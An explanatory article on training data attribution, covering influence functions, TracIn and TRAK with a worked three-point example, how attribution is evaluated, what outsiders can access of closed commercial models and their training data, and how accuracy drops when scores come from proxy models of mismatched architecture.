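# Training data attribution without access to the model: proxy models and the accuracy they lose

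## How gradients trace a prediction to training examples

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output of a machine-learning model. The examples may be photographs, paragraphs or piano recordings, and the output may be a class label or the next word of a text. An attribution method gives each example a number, called its attribution score. Each score applies to only one output, because the same photograph can matter a lot to one prediction and hardly at all to another. Developers use the scores to find faulty data and to select data for further training. Data providers are also interested in the scores, because fair payment for their work requires some measure of each contribution's effect.

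The leading methods compute the scores from a model's weights, the numbers set during training, of which a large model has billions. Companies that sell access to their models mostly keep the weights secret. An outsider who wants to explain the predictions of such a model (the target model) can compute scores on another model that is open to inspection (a proxy model) or find another workaround, but will usually lose accuracy. That loss has to be measured against the accuracy of the same methods under full access, meaning with the target's weights, architecture and training details. The outsider also needs to know the candidate training examples. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue that without them the task largely breaks down, leaving the separate problem of guessing whether a given example was in the training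 set.

### The counterfactual question

"Contributed" has a causal sense here. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change if a given training point had been absent. The ideal answer is a difference between two training runs, which Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, write as

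$$\mathcal{I}(S; z_*) = \ell(\hat\theta^{\setminus S}; z_*) - \ell(\hat\theta; z_*).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the weights after training on all the data, and $\hat\theta^{\setminus S}$ is the weights after retraining by the same procedure without the examples in $S$. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly a model does on the test example $z_*$. A positive value means the model does worse without $S$, so $S$ helped.

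Computing this difference directly takes at least one extra training run per example. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so scoring them all means training the network 50,000 more times. Training is also partly random. A run's random seed determines such things as the initial weights and the order of the data, so two seeds give two different models from the same data and settings. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained small image networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and found that the variance in outputs due to the seed was typically 3.4 times the variance due to the choice of half. The effect of removing a single photograph is very hard to detect amid this variation, so every comparison needs averaging over many runs.

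Measuring the effect of groups of examples takes even more retraining, since a set of $n$ examples has $2^n$ subsets. A method called datamodels trains on only a random sample of subsets, then uses regression to fit one score per example so that the scores best predict the models' outputs. Its scores are good, but it requires training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models, according to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023). That isn't feasible for a large language model, where a single training run is already a major expense.

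### Influence functions

The methods that need less compute use derivatives instead of retraining the model. A gradient has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss on an example would change if that weight moved slightly. Training computes gradients on training examples and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss. The Hessian is a square table of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how the gradient changes as the weights move. A single example can shift the weights a long way in directions where the curvature is weak, because the rest of the data constrain them less there.

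Koh and Liang's derivation takes only a few steps. Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $n$ training examples and $\hat\theta$ the weights that minimise it. Give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training now minimises $R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$, and call the resulting shift in the weights $\Delta$. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0.$$

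For a small shift, the first term is roughly $\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta$, with $H$ the Hessian of $R$. But $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero, because $\hat\theta$ was the old minimum. Dropping terms of higher order leaves $H\Delta + \varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0$, and therefore

$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Removing the example amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. The effect of the shift on a test example follows from multiplying it by the test example's own gradient:

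$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This is the influence function in the form used for attribution. Computing it requires the final weights, the gradients of both examples at those weights, and the curvature over the training set, but no retraining.

The derivation assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point and that training has reached that point. Neither assumption holds for neural networks. Koh and Liang tested how much this matters by removing examples and retraining. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, where the assumptions do hold, predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small convolutional network that had not converged, they added a constant to the Hessian to keep it invertible and still found a correlation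 of 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. But that network had only 2,616 weights, and retraining started from the trained weights rather than from scratch, so the result was encouraging but limited evidence. Large models also have Hessians too big to invert directly, since a model with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Current implementations therefore approximate the Hessian, and EK-FAC is the approximation that appears most often in recent comparisons.

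### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoided the Hessian by following the training run instead of imagining a different one. Suppose that at step $t$ the optimiser uses the training example $z$ and moves the weights from $w_t$ to $w_t - \eta_t \nabla\ell(w_t,z)$, where $\eta_t$ is the step size. To first order, the loss on a test example $z'$ then falls by

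$$\eta_t\, \nabla\ell(w_t, z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t, z').$$

The product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, meaning the step on $z$ lowered the loss on $z'$, and negative when they point in opposite directions, meaning the step raised it. The total contribution of $z$ is the sum of these amounts over all the steps that used it. In the idealised version, which measures the actual drop in loss at each step, the contributions of all training examples sum exactly to the drop in test loss over the whole run.

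Nobody stores the weights at every step of a long run, but developers do save checkpoints, copies of the weights at intervals. The practical form of TracIn sums over $k$ of these. Write $g_i(z)$ for the gradient of the loss on $z$ at the $i$-th checkpoint, and $\eta_i$ for the step size in the stretch of training that leads up to it. The score is then

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \eta_1\, g_1(z)\cdot g_1(z') + \dots + \eta_k\, g_k(z)\cdot g_k(z').$$

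The method needs weights from several points in training, together with the step sizes. On a small digit classifier, the first-order approximation introduced little error, and predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. Using only a few checkpoints is less reliable, and a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also names it as a possible source of error. Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the final one did, because late in training the loss has flattened and the gradients are small. An outsider with only the finished model is limited to this less informative final checkpoint.

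TracIn also measures something slightly different from the influence function. It tracks how the loss came down during training, while the influence function estimates what removing an example would do. The two differ when the training set contains duplicates. Deleting one of two identical copies may change nothing, so a score based on removal is near zero for each copy, even if the model learned something important from the pair. Garima and colleagues consider this a flaw in defining influence by removal, but a score near zero is correct for somebody who wants to know what deleting one copy would achieve.

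### TRAK

TRAK, from Park and colleagues, combines a curvature correction with two techniques that make it practical to compute and stable. It uses a model output $f$, which for a classifier is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. TRAK first replaces the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights. This turns a network with millions of weights into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, and statisticians have long had a good formula for how leaving out one example affects a logistic regression.

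The gradients are far too long to store for every example, so TRAK multiplies each by a random matrix $P$ that shrinks it from millions of entries to a few hundred or a few thousand. Random projection of this kind approximately preserves the products between gradients, which are all that the formula uses. With $\phi(z) = P^\top \nabla f(z)$ for the shortened gradient of the test example and $\Phi$ for the table of shortened training gradients, one trained model yields the scores

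$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^\top (\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q.$$

The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ replaces the Hessian. The diagonal matrix $Q$ holds $1-p$ for each training example, so examples the model already classifies with confidence get little weight.

To reduce the effect of the random seed, TRAK repeats the calculation on $M$ models, each trained on a random part of the data. It averages the $Q$ matrices and the remaining factor separately, multiplies the two averages, and then sets very small scores to zero. The method therefore needs the weights of several trained copies and, in practice, the recipe and computing power to train them. Zhang and colleagues used ten copies for their image and music models and five for a language model. Checkpoints from the same run can replace some of the separate copies with a modest loss of accuracy.

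### An example by hand

A model with two weights is small enough to work through in full. It predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its loss is half the squared error. The training set has three points: *a* with input (1, 0) and label 1, *b* with input (0, 1) and label 2, and *c* with input (1, 1) and label 6. The weights $w = (2, 3)$ minimise the average loss. With these weights, the model predicts 2, 3 and 5, so its errors (prediction minus label) are 1, 1 and −1.

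For this model a gradient is simply the error times the input, which gives (1, 0) for *a*, (0, 1) for *b* and (−1, −1) for *c*. They sum to zero, as they must at a minimum. Take a test point with input (2, 1) and label 4. The model predicts 7, the error is 3, the loss is 4.5 and the gradient is (6, 3). The Hessian and its inverse are

$$H = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

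A single TracIn term with step size 1 is the dot product of the gradients: $6\cdot1 + 3\cdot0 = 6$ for *a*, 3 for *b* and −9 for *c*. (Each product also factors into a product of the two errors and a product of the two inputs, and something similar holds in each layer of a large network.) The influence function instead takes the dot product of $H^{-1}(6,3)^\top = (9, 0)^\top$ with each training gradient and divides by $n = 3$. The last column below comes from deleting each point and refitting the model.

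| Removed point | Gradient product | Influence estimate of change in test loss | Actual change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 6 | +3 | +13.5 |
| *b* | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | −9 | −3 | −4.5 |

The influence function correctly gives *b* no credit, but the gradient product gives it some. Removing *b* raises the second weight from 3 to 5 and lowers the first from 2 to 1 to keep fitting the other points, and for this test input the two changes cancel. The influence function accounts for this compensation through the Hessian, which the gradient product leaves out. TRAK's middle factor also accounts for it. The gradient of the output here is just the input, so $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z)$ is (1, 0), and *b* again receives zero. The influence estimates have the right signs and the right order, but they are too small because the derivation treats removal as a tiny change, and removing one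 point of three is a large one.

### The linear datamodeling score

In a real network no one can fill in the last column for every example. Park and colleagues proposed a test that needs some hundreds of retrained models, and most of the field has adopted it. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, works as follows. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, often half the data each, and train a model on each one. Record the output $f_{S_j}(z)$ of each model on a test example $z$. Then predict those outputs from the attribution scores alone, by adding up the scores of the examples in each subset, and compare the two lists:

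$$\text{LDS}(z) = \text{Spearman}\Big(\big\{f_{S_j}(z)\big\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(z)\Big\}_{j=1}^m\Big).$$

Spearman's correlation compares only ranks. It is 1 when the two lists have the same order, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. A method's LDS is this correlation averaged over many test examples.

The three-point model has three subsets of size two. The output is the negative of the test loss, so higher is better. Training on *a* and *b* gives 0, training on *a* and *c* gives −4.5, and training on *b* and *c* gives −18. The influence scores of *a*, *b* and *c* are 3, 0 and −3, and their sums over these subsets are also 3, 0 and −3. The sums are in the same order as the outputs, so the LDS is 1, even though the sizes were badly off. If another method scored the points 1, 2 and −3, its sums would be 3, −2 and −1, which puts the second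 and third subsets in the wrong order. Without ties, Spearman's correlation is $1 - 6\sum d^2/(m(m^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference in rank and $m$ is the number of subsets, so this method's LDS is $1 - 6\cdot 2/24 = 0.5$.

The sum in the formula assumes that effects add up, so a method cannot score higher for identifying examples that matter only in combination. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) illustrates this limit with four groups of data. Noise from the seed also lowers the score. Park and colleagues trained five models per subset and averaged their outputs, which reduces the noise but does not remove it. Vary and colleagues show that the measured correlation equals the true correlation divided by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the ratio of seed variance to subset variance and $R$ is the number of models per subset. They derive this for the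 ordinary correlation, which differed from the rank correlation by at most about 0.02 in their tests. On CIFAR-10 they found a ratio of 3.43, so a perfect method would score about 0.77 with five models per subset and 0.48 with one. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, the ratio was 0.39, so a perfect method would score about 0.96 with five models. Scores from different protocols therefore cannot be compared directly.

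### Two other tests

Finding mislabelled examples is a test that takes less computation. The experimenter changes some of the training labels, usually 10 per cent, trains a model and scores each training example's influence on its own loss. A mislabelled example should score high, because the rest of the data tends not to support its label, so the model could only have learned it from the example itself. In Koh and Liang's spam-detection set of 4,147 emails, inspecting emails in order of influence found the altered labels faster than inspecting them at random or in order of training loss. On CIFAR-10, Garima and colleagues recovered more than 80 per cent of the altered labels in the first fifth of TracIn's ranking, while influence functions restricted to the last layer recovered less than half. Other studies summarise the whole ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled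 example ranks above a randomly chosen correct one, where guessing gives 0.5.

A good result on this test does not guarantee good attribution, because the test measures only an example's effect on itself, while attribution connects a training example with some other prediction. TracIn shows how much the two can differ. Park and colleagues compared several methods' scores on CIFAR-10 with datamodel scores, which take a lot of computation, using only the examples to which datamodels give some weight. The correlation with datamodel scores was 0.00 for TracIn and 0.26 for TRAK with 100 models.

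The removal test, also known as the brittleness test, stays closer to the counterfactual definition. It involves deleting the training examples with the highest scores for one prediction, retraining the model, and checking whether the prediction flips. A better ranking flips the prediction with fewer deletions. By this test, TRAK scores from 100 models did about as well as datamodel scores from 50,000. The test doesn't assess the lower part of the ranking, but for many purposes only the top matters.

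Park and colleagues also used removal to distinguish texts that influence a model's answer from texts that only resemble it. They fine-tuned a small language model, mT5, on short texts that state facts, then deleted some of the texts, retrained the model and measured how often it still answered related questions correctly. Deleting the texts that TRAK ranked highest cut accuracy by 34 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the texts that a standard search algorithm found shared the most wording with the questions, and 12 per cent for the texts that annotators had marked as stating the fact. A search engine can find text that supports an answer without access to any model, but finding the text that caused the answer seems to require something that depends on the model.

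### What full access achieves

When the model's weights are available, the LDS is commonly between 0.2 and 0.5. The table shows results for models that are often used in this literature. ResNet-9 is a small image classifier, the Music Transformer generates piano music, and GPT-2 is a language model with 124 million weights, fine-tuned here on Wikipedia text.

| Model and data | Method | LDS | Measured by |
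|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | TRAK, 100 models | 0.355 | Park and colleagues |
| ResNet-9, cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 | TRAK, 10 models | 0.324 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Music Transformer, piano pieces | TRAK, 10 models | 0.458 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | TRAK, 5 models | 0.169 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | Influence functions (EK-FAC), 10 models | 0.464 | Vary and colleagues |

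Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) report more scores for GPT-2 in *Bergson*, a software library that implements several methods. TrackStar, an influence method that compresses gradients to scale to very large training sets, scored 0.184. EK-FAC without compression scored 0.257. SOURCE, which divides the training run into a few segments and approximates the curvature within each, scored 0.387. The gap between 0.257 and the 0.464 in the table is probably due largely to averaging over ten models, though the two teams also used different training settings and retrained differently.

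*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does far better, reaching 0.983 in the same comparison. It computes the influence function exactly by differentiating through every step of training, with the seed and data order fixed so that the same data always produce the same model. This removes seed noise, so the method estimates how one particular model would have turned out with other data. In tests that removed a random 1 per cent of the training set, MAGIC reached 0.96 on ResNet-9 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 on ResNet-9 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B, so they may score below their usual range of 0.2 to 0.5 on larger models or when few examples are removed.

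MAGIC also requires the most access, because whoever does the attribution must control the training run. Quirke and colleagues point out that MAGIC and SOURCE both need intermediate checkpoints. For models such as Llama, whose maker publishes only the final weights, these methods work only on fine-tuning that users do themselves.

A proxy is best judged against the score that the same method gets, in the same experiment, from a model of the target's own design. This baseline varies considerably. An LDS of 0.16 would nearly match TRAK's score on GPT-2 in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, but would be only about a third of its score on the Music Transformer.

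## What an outsider can see of a closed model

Several groups want attribution for models they do not own. Writers and musicians may want payment for work that went into a model. Auditors want to trace a false or harmful answer to the data behind it, and researchers want to study the models that people use. Companies that pay to have a closed model fine-tuned on their own records want to find the records that cause its mistakes. What these groups can do depends on how much the owner reveals about the model and its training data.

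### The access settings

Zhang and colleagues sort the cases by what the outsider knows about the model. They write a model's configuration as $\phi = (\gamma, \eta)$, where $\gamma$ is the architecture family, such as transformer or residual network, and $\eta$ covers the settings within that family, such as the number and width of layers. Training with this configuration on a dataset $S$ produces the model $f$. A query function $Q$ returns the output of $f$ for any input, but not how $f$ computes it. The outsider knows $S$ in every case.

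| Setting | What the outsider has | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | $\gamma$, $\eta$, $f$ and $Q$ | Nothing |
| Known architecture with queries | $\gamma$ and $Q$ | Computing the target's gradients; retraining the target exactly |
| Known architecture only | $\gamma$ | The same, and comparing a proxy's outputs with the target's |
| Queries only | $Q$ | Computing the target's gradients; knowing which family a proxy should belong to |
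| No access | A rough idea of what the model is for | All of the above |
| Full configuration, no trained model | $\gamma$ and $\eta$ | Computing gradients at trained weights without first paying for the training |

Current models illustrate each row. The Swiss AI Initiative publishes the weights and training recipe of its language model Apertus, which gives outsiders full access. Gemini 2.5 belongs in the second row. In its 2025 technical report, Google describes the models as sparse mixtures of experts, transformers that send each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of their many subnetworks. Once Google retires these models, outsiders will no longer be able to query them and will know only the architecture.

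Outsiders can only query GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, covers prompting and settings but does not describe the network. Most people have no access to GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for biological research, because OpenAI restricts it to approved organisations (*Changelog*, 2026). The last row describes a shortage of computing power or time, not secrecy. For example, a team may want to choose data for fine-tuning Gemma 4, a Google model with public weights, before paying for the training.

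An outsider who cannot query the target model is also limited to explaining outputs that somebody else has recorded, such as a published answer or a letter refusing a loan.

Whether an architecture counts as known also depends on how finely one divides the families. Nearly all current language models are transformers, so an outsider could probably guess $\gamma$ for GPT-6 Astra correctly at that level. But a mixture of experts differs a good deal from a network like GPT-2, which uses all its weights for every token. Zhang and colleagues tested no mixtures of experts, so their results do not show whether the two count as one family for this purpose.

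### What commercial interfaces return

Zhang and colleagues assume that a query returns probabilities, or the raw numbers from which the network computes them. Commercial interfaces now often return less. When OpenAI offers probabilities, it gives them only for the tokens in the model's own answer and up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position, according to its reference page *Create chat completion*. The full distribution covers many thousands of tokens. An outsider who wants the model's loss on a particular paragraph would have to ask about one token at a time, and would get no probability whenever the true next token fell outside the top 20.

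GPT-6 Astra does not return log probabilities, according to the changelog from when OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. The developer guide says the rest of the GPT-6 family returns them only with reasoning switched off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that option, but GPT-6.1 Sol does not. Terra reasons by default, so its probabilities come from a mode that customers do not normally use. The guide does not cover the GPT-6.2 models, which OpenAI released on 17 November.

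Google has also reduced access to token probabilities. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced that developers could see the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives. J_Kvt later reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. According to a reply on the forum, this was intended and applied to all 3.X models. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but it matches what J_Kvt observed. As of 2025, Anthropic's interface returned no token probabilities for its Claude models.

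These restrictions affect the second and fourth rows of the table. An outsider can still roughly estimate the probabilities of short answers by sending GPT-6 Astra the same question many times and counting the answers. This doesn't work for long texts, because the model will almost never write the same paragraph twice.

A fine-tuning interface gives another kind of access, since the customer chooses some of the training data and can observe how the model changes. This route is closing at OpenAI. On its deprecations page, OpenAI gives three dates:

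- On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one.
- On 2 July it also shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers.

Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a customer who wants to explain the outputs of a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 has only a few weeks left to collect them.

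Google still sells fine-tuning, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* explains how customers can train Gemini on their own examples of inputs and desired outputs. In June, the news site StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) listed the eligible models as Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5. The software company Tessl reports on its blog that business customers can fine-tune Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models.

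The companies also differ in what they disclose about architecture. Google names the architecture family of Gemini 2.5 and discloses much more about its open models. For example, its model page *Gemma 4 31B* lists 25.2 billion total weights for the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4. Zhang and colleagues cite GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as typical of commercial models whose developers disclose neither weights nor architecture.

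### When the training data is known

Every row of the table assumes that the outsider has the complete training set. Besides the need for candidate examples, Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for this assumption: developers often disclose training sets for transparency or to comply with the law, and many commercial interfaces let users supply their own fine-tuning data.

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model on 5,000 support conversations has all of that data and can score each conversation's influence on an answer. But the scores cover only fine-tuning, the last stage of training. If a wrong answer comes from something the model learned in pretraining, the long first stage on general text, a ranking by score will still put one of the conversations at the top, even though none of them caused the error.

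The assumption also holds for models whose makers publish their pretraining data. The French company Pleias, for example, trains its language models on open corpora. The assumption fails for most commercial models' pretraining data, which is a problem for contributors who want payment. A novelist has their own novels to use as candidates, but the methods also need the rest of the training data, because the Hessian and TRAK's correction matrix both depend on the whole set. To train a proxy the way Zhang and colleagues do, the novelist would need the same data the target's developer used.

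A fair payment also depends on how the novels rank against the rest of the training set, which the novelist doesn't have. The novelist could substitute a public corpus, but the scores would then describe a model trained on different text. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy this would lose, since they trained all their proxies on the target model's own dataset.

### What disclosure law requires

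To support the claim that developers disclose their data, Zhang and colleagues cite two bills from the US Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023 and the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024, which would have made companies inform government bodies about their data sources. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, however, is in force. Its Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using a template from the AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing such models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the summaries are supposed to help people exercise their rights, especially in copyright and data protection.

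The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's explanatory notice, and enforcement began a year later. That week, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted the summaries that the lab, a group at Trinity College Dublin, had found. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* records that the count had risen to 80 by December, but that the group could find no summary for 46 models that seemed to need one, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. No central registry exists, so some of the missing summaries may exist but be hard to find.

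The group grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. Small developers with open data did best.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |

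A model can get a C even when its developer discloses very little detail. Gemma 4 has the same grades as Gemini 3 Pro, and its summary, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), is eight pages long. The form offers three size bands for text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Asked for a list of large public datasets, Google names none and writes that the data come from "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". It gives much the same answer when asked for the most relevant domain names. Google does disclose that it used chats with its Gemini apps and synthetic data from Gemini 3 models, but it identifies no individual chat or document.

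More conscientious answers would help only up to a point, because the form asks for datasets and web domains, and even a complete answer could go no further than naming a website. A newspaper might learn that a developer had crawled its site, but not which articles remained after the filtering and deduplication that usually precede training. Other summaries have the same structure. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a website that collects them, lists their contents as size bands, cut-off dates and yes-or-no answers about types of source. In *AI*, a statement on the template, the European Federation of Journalists complains that legislators meant the template to help enforce copyright, but that the final version requires too little detail to do so.

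Access to a model and access to its training data are separate. Anyone can download Gemma 4's weights and compute the gradient of any text, but nobody outside Google has the list of texts to score. The customer with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 has the complete list of fine-tuning examples but no gradients. A proxy model can help that customer by replacing the missing gradients, but it cannot supply the list of training texts that Gemma 4's users lack.

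### Attribution and membership inference

Without a list of the training data, an outsider can still test whether a particular text was in the training set. This test, called membership inference, gives a yes-or-no answer or a probability. Attribution assumes the text was in the training set and estimates how much it affected a given output.

Whether a text was in the training set and whether it affected an output are separate questions. A text can be in the training set without affecting the output, as with point *b* in the three-point example, whose removal left the test loss unchanged. The gradient formulas also return a number for any text, including text the target was not trained on, in which case the number estimates the effect of adding it to the training set. A high score from a proxy therefore does not show that the target's developer used a contributor's work.

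Some membership tests need neither a model's weights nor its token probabilities. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and other closed models this way. They chose passages containing words that are hard to predict from context and checked whether the model could reconstruct those words. A model that has never seen the passage should usually fail, so success suggests memorisation. The method identified many memorised texts.

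A model that can't complete a novel's sentences may still have been trained on the novel, because a model can learn from a text without memorising it. If it can complete them, it may have learned them from a pirated edition or from reviews that quote the book, so the completions don't show which copy was the source. Even firm proof that the novel was in the training set would not show whether it affected the answer the novelist wants to be paid for.

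## Training a proxy model: how closely its architecture must match

An outsider builds a proxy model by guessing the target's design and training a model of that design on the same data. The guess will rarely be exactly right, so the method is useful only if a wrong guess reduces accuracy only slightly. Zhang and colleagues measured this reduction for image, music and text models.

### The procedure

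An outsider who knows the target's architecture family $\gamma$ fills in the remaining settings with a plausible guess $\eta'$ and trains

$$f' = \mathcal{A}'(S;\,(\gamma, \eta')).$$

Here $S$ is the target's own training set. The training algorithm $\mathcal{A}'$ also has a prime because the outsider has to guess how the owner trained the target, including the optimiser, the step sizes and the number of epochs (passes through the data). An outsider who does not know the family guesses the family too, usually from the target's task, and trains with $(\gamma', \eta')$.

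The outsider then computes the scores by running TRAK on several copies of the proxy, each trained on a random half of the data. Zhang and colleagues compressed each example's gradient to 512 numbers for images and music and to 2,048 for text. The outsider has not needed the target for any step so far.

Testing the scores is different. Zhang and colleagues drew 50 random halves of the training set and, for each half $S_j$, used a copy $f_{S_j}$ of the target trained on that half alone. They took these copies from *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), an open library that stores trained models so that other researchers need not repeat the training. The test is the linear datamodeling score with its two ingredients taken from different models:

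$$\text{LDS}_f(z) = \text{Spearman}\Big(\big\{f_{S_j}(z)\big\}_{j=1}^{50},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(z; f')\Big\}_{j=1}^{50}\Big).$$

The outputs come from the target $f$ and the scores from the proxy $f'$.

### Why the target must supply the ground truth

Retraining the proxy 50 times and testing its scores against its own outputs would be easier, but this would only measure how well the scores explain the proxy, and simple models are easy to explain. Deng and colleagues found that influence functions did well on logistic regression for handwritten digits when tested against retrained logistic regressions, but the LDS of most methods dropped significantly on a small neural network trained on the same digits. The easier test would therefore make logistic regression look like an excellent proxy for any target.

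The three-point model from earlier shows how wrong the easier test can be. Here, a proxy ignores the inputs and always predicts the average of its training labels. Trained on *a*, *b* and *c*, whose labels are 1, 2 and 6, it predicts 3. Its influence scores for the test point, whose label is 4, are −2/3 for *a*, −1/3 for *b* and 1 for *c*. The outputs in the table are negative test losses, as before.

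| Training subset | Sum of the proxy's scores | Output of the retrained proxy | Output of the retrained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | −1 | −3.125 | 0 |
| *a* and *c* | 1/3 | −0.125 | −4.5 |
| *b* and *c* | 2/3 | 0 | −18 |

The sums rise in the same order as the proxy's outputs, so the proxy's LDS against itself is 1. The target's outputs fall as the sums rise, so the proxy's LDS against the target is −1. The proxy's prediction for the test point is too low, while the target's prediction of 7 is too high. Point *a* has a low label, so it helps the target and hurts the proxy, and *c* does the reverse.

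An outsider cannot run the correct test on a closed model because it requires retraining the target. Zhang and colleagues could run it because their targets are small open models that stand in for closed ones. They note that the 50 copies differ in their data and seeds, so the LDS describes how models with the target's configuration respond to their data. But a customer usually wants to explain the one trained model that a company is selling, and no standard score measures that.

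### The results

The image target was ResNet-9, trained on 5,000 photographs of cats and dogs. It is a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input. Some of the proxies were variants of ResNet-9. The wide version has more channels (parallel feature maps) in each layer, the small version has fewer, the deep version has twice as many blocks in each stage, and TinyResNet leaves out a stage. Another proxy, ResNet-18, is a standard, deeper residual network with four stages of two blocks each. The other image proxies were a plain convolutional network, a network of three fully connected layers, and logistic regression, none of which has residual connections.

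The music target was a six-layer Music Transformer trained on 5,000 piano sequences, and the proxies had three or nine layers. The text target was GPT-2, fine-tuned on 4,656 passages from WikiText-2.

The table omits the proxies that Zhang and colleagues trained by distillation, which scored about the same. The last column compares each proxy with one that has the same architecture as the target.

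| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS | LDS lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same design | 1 | 0.324 | – |
| | ResNet-9, wide | 1.57 | 0.324 | 0% |
| | ResNet-9, small | 0.25 | 0.284 | 12% |
| | ResNet-9, deep | 2.28 | 0.277 | 14% |
| | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 35% |
| | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 | 58% |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 69% |
| | Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 | 83% |
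| | Three fully connected layers | 0.041 | 0.052 | 84% |
| Music Transformer | Same design, 6 layers | 1 | 0.458 | – |
| | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 | 2% |
| | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 | 37% |
| GPT-2 | Same design | 1 | 0.169 | – |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 3% |
| | TinyStories-GPT2-3M | 0.03 | 0.104 | 38% |

A fourth text proxy, GPT-2 Medium, ran out of memory.

The percentages are a better guide than the raw scores. All proxies for one target are scored against the same 50 retrained copies, so under Vary and colleagues' formula, seed noise lowers their scores by the same factor. Dividing one score by another cancels that factor.

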